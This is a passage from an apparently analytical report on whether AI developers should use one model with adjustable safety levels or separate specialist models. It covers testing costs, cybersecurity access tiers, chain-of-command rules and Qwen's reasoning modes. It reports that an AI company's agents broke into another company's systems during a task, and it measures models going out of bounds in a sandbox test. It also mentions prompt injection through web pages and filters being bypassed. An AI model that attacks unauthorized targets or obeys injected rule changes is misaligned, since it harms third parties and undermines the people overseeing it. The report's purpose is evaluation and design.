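Using one model doesn't reduce the number of harm tests. At the 300 test answers per level worked out in the previous section, ten levels need 3,000, whether the answers come from one model or ten, because a conditioned model's results at one level don't establish how it will behave at another. Testing only the most permissive level isn't enough, because the stricter ones may not be safer. In the LambdaMix example about marketing, the balanced setting gave a more harmful answer than the most permissive one.

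Also, 300 answers without a violation give 95% confidence about only one level at a time. If all ten levels had a true violation rate of exactly 1%, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one would pass by luck. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 530 answers per level, or 5,300 in total, again the same for both arrangements.

A single model saves work on general tests, such as those for factual knowledge, coding and the languages it can handle, because most of the results should carry over between safety levels. The table uses invented but plausible numbers of test answers, with the simpler figure of 300 for harm.

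| Tests | One model, ten levels | Ten specialists |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, 5,000 per model | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Harm, 300 per level | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Usefulness, 200 per level | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Changes of setting, 20 for each of 90 changes | 1,800 | 0 |
| Total | 11,800 | 55,000 |

The fourth row covers work that only the conditioned model requires. Ten levels allow 90 different switches from one level to another, and the developer needs to know that a conversation that began at a permissive level becomes strict when the setting does. Specialists need a check that each request reaches the right model, but ordinary software tests can do that.

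Repairs can reverse the result. If the developer finds a fault at a single level, retraining that specialist means repeating 5,500 tests, while any change to the conditioned model could affect all ten levels, so the developer has to repeat all 11,800. If the fault comes from something the specialists share, such as incorrect information about a drug, the conditioned model requires fewer tests once at least three specialists need retraining.

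Developers can share some work even between separate models. The prompts and grading instructions take the most human effort, and developers need to write them only once, but each model still has to produce its own answers. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a suite of test scenarios, based on the company's rules for model behaviour, that OpenAI runs on successive models.

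With a conditioned model, the developer would test for dangerous abilities mainly at the most permissive level, where refusals hide them least. If the developer trains specialists instead, a permissive specialist needs its own tests. Results from the common base model aren't enough, because further training on a dangerous subject can add ability.

Specialists can also fall behind when the general model improves, as OpenAI's cybersecurity models did. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that the company has released four of them this year, starting with GPT-5.4-Cyber in April. The general model GPT-6 Astra came out in September, but its cyber version did not follow until November 5, so for over a month the newest specialist was a generation behind. Old versions also need maintenance. TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* gives February 1, 2027 as the retirement date for GPT-5.5-Cyber Preview,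 and that model's remaining users have to switch before then.

### What developers do in practice

Cybersecurity is the clearest case because the same request can come from someone repairing a system or someone attacking it. OpenAI and Anthropic both give vetted professionals a more permissive service than the public gets, but they build it differently.

OpenAI trains a separate model for finding and confirming exploitable weaknesses in software, described in its *GPT‑6 Cyber*. Riley reports that the model is a version of Astra trained specifically for authorized research. Access depends on the customer rather than the prompt, and is limited to a few approved customers in Daybreak Red, the part of OpenAI's security program meant for offensive-style work such as testing a client's defences. By default, requests must come from approved networks. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused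 AI model*, attributes the restriction to concern that the model could make cyberattacks much worse in the wrong hands.

Anthropic mostly changes the safeguards around its models. Its general models have filters that block most cyber work. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three access tiers with reduced filtering for vetted customers. Every tier includes Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which the public can also use. The program also includes Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had previously opened only to selected organizations.

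According to *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, higher tiers have fewer blocks but stricter requirements for identity checks and security. The lowest tier covers defensive work such as analysing malicious software, and individuals can apply for it. Testing a system by attacking it requires the next tier, which is open only to organizations. Members of every tier must accept data retention, which makes misuse easier to investigate.

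Biology and government are less well documented. In August 2025, OpenAI announced in its GPT-5 system card a program to give vetted life-science customers a "less restricted version" of the model. This could mean different training or only weaker filters. In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov for US national security customers and said it refuses less when working with classified information. Anthropic calls these custom models, which suggests separate training.

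| Service | Who can use it | How it differs from the public service |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Cyber | approved Daybreak Red customers | separately trained version of Astra |
| Anthropic's cyber tiers | vetted professionals and organizations | same models with fewer blocks, plus Mythos |
| GPT-5 for life sciences (2025) | vetted research customers | less restricted, method unclear |
| Claude Gov (2025) | US national security customers | custom models, probably separately trained |

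None of these services uses a conditioned policy with a numerical safety level. Anthropic's cyber program comes closest, since the same model serves several levels, but filters outside the model make the adjustment. This design has the same weakness as a permissive setting, because the public model can do the blocked work if its filters miss a request. The filters also stop legitimate users, and Anthropic says it is still working to reduce false alarms for people writing secure code.

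Training a separate cyber model hasn't removed the dangerous abilities from OpenAI's general model, Astra, either. Riley reports that OpenAI rates both Astra and GPT-6 Cyber Critical for cybersecurity risk, the highest rating in its framework. OpenAI says the cyber model beats Astra on most cyber tasks. Irregular, a security lab named in the cyber model's system card, found the two broadly comparable, except that the cyber model did better on long tasks with many steps. So keeping GPT-6 Cyber from the public withholds some ability and, presumably, a greater willingness to help, but Astra, which OpenAI sells more widely, has much of the same ability.

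Separate training did allow a model that is more permissive in one way and stricter in another. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while working on an assigned task. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-6 Cyber to attack only targets that a researcher has authorized. To test this, OpenAI gives the model a difficult assignment in an environment with other services that are easy to break into but off limits. Without special safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber went out of bounds in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. With the instructions, the observed rate was zero.

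That is a large improvement, but the two specialists come from different generations, so the comparison can't show whether Astra with the right instructions would have done as well. It does show the limits of describing safety as one dial, because a security researcher needs a model that refuses less but stays in bounds more. A conditioned model with a single input from strict to permissive would probably have learned to go out of bounds more as it refused less, unless its training data separated the two behaviors.

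### Who may change the setting

If one model serves several safety levels and reads the level from its prompt, it needs a rule for whose instructions count. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish such a rule.

OpenAI sets out its chain of command in the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, which it revised on October 29, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the text with the previous version and found this chain of command fundamentally unchanged. Instructions at the highest level, called root, can come only from the Spec itself.

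*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* explains which behaviours are adjustable:

- **Hard rules** hold whatever a developer or user asks. They mostly forbid things, such as helping with catastrophic or directly violent acts.
- **User-level defaults**, such as objectivity, apply until someone explicitly asks for something else.
- **Guidelines**, such as tone, can also change with the context, without an explicit request.

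Under this order, the developer of the children's service can forbid drug doses, and a user who claims to be a doctor can't undo that. The developer of the clinicians' service can allow doses unless a hard rule forbids them. Neither developer can make the model more permissive than the hard rules allow, so the model's most permissive intended behaviour is the same for every developer with ordinary access.

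Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, has a similar order, with Anthropic first, then operators (the companies that build services on the model), then users. It calls this a rough order of trust, not a strict hierarchy. Operators can restrict what users may change or give them more freedom, up to the level of trust that operators themselves have. But operators cannot remove some protections for users, and a few hard constraints apply to everyone.

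Under the constitution, Claude should also look harder at a request to unlock a behaviour than at a request to be more careful. This suits a safety setting well, because a false claim of authority does less damage if it can only make the model stricter. But it makes things harder for people like the clinician who needs to know a dose and whose operator forgot to say so.

These documents describe what the companies want, but a model still has to learn it. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, partly because training can't cover every situation and the models may generalize in ways nobody intended. Mowshowitz notes that the new version lists model failures, harmful instructions from users or developers, and manipulation by third parties as sources of risk. Any of the three could lead a model to act at the wrong safety level. For example, a web page the model reads during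 a task might contain text that claims to change the model's rules.

For this reason, an order of authority inside the model is weaker protection than an access tier. OpenAI checks a Daybreak Red customer's account and network before a request reaches GPT-6 Cyber, so the check doesn't depend on the model's judgement. A developer can reasonably let the model set tone or moderate caution based on its instructions, and keep the level that would do serious damage if misused behind this kind of check.

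### Qwen's split between thinking and non-thinking models

No company has published a comparison of one model with an adjustable safety level against specialist models in a commercial product. The closest case is from Qwen, the Alibaba team that trained several of the models in earlier sections, and it concerns reasoning effort rather than safety.

Qwen3, released in April 2025, had two modes in a single model. According to Qwen's documentation, the thinking mode was for complex problems in logic, mathematics and coding, and the non-thinking mode gave quick answers in ordinary conversation. Users could switch modes with a short command in the prompt. To build in both modes, Qwen took a model it had trained to reason and fine-tuned it on a mix of examples with and without written reasoning.

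The resulting model could also handle an intermediate case that Qwen had not trained it on, which was a form of interpolation. If a program cut the model's reasoning short at a chosen length and told it to answer, it answered from the incomplete reasoning.

In July 2025, after talking to its users, Qwen dropped the switch and announced that it would train the two kinds of model separately to get the best possible quality. Willison noted that the first new release, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, was a non-reasoning model only, and that it had improved significantly by Qwen's own scores. A thinking model of the same size followed within days. The table gives Qwen's scores on competition mathematics (AIME 2025) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

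| Mode | Version | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-thinking | April, switchable | 24.7 | 62.9 |
| Non-thinking | July, separate | 70.3 | 77.5 |
| Thinking | April, switchable | 81.5 | 71.1 |
| Thinking | July, separate | 92.3 | 81.1 |

Both of the separate July models did much better than the switchable one in the same mode, but they also had more training. According to the thinking version's model card, Qwen had spent three further months scaling up the model's reasoning. A switchable model with the same three months might have improved almost as much, but Qwen did not release one for comparison.

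Qwen's technical report on the April models measures the gap better and finds a much smaller one. The company tested a 32-billion-parameter model before and after adding the non-thinking mode. In thinking mode, its accuracy on the 2024 version of the mathematics test fell from about 84% to about 82%. Qwen suggested that training on a broader range of tasks caused the drop, and accepted it in exchange for versatility. A positive gap of two points is similar to the small losses in the better-matched experiments on safety levels, although here too the mode switch wasn't the only thing that changed.

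The split also made it harder to use both modes. Willison gives the size of the full-precision July model as 437.91 gigabytes, so a user who wanted both modes had to store almost 876 gigabytes and either run two models or keep swapping them. Specialists built as small adapters on one base model would avoid most of this.

Qwen later recombined the modes in Qwen3.5, released in February 2026, which thinks by default but lets developers turn thinking off. The quality problem that Qwen cited in 2025 was therefore not a permanent obstacle to combining modes in one model, at least for reasoning effort. The problem may have come from the training methods of the time, or the remaining loss in quality may have become small enough to accept for the convenience of a single model.
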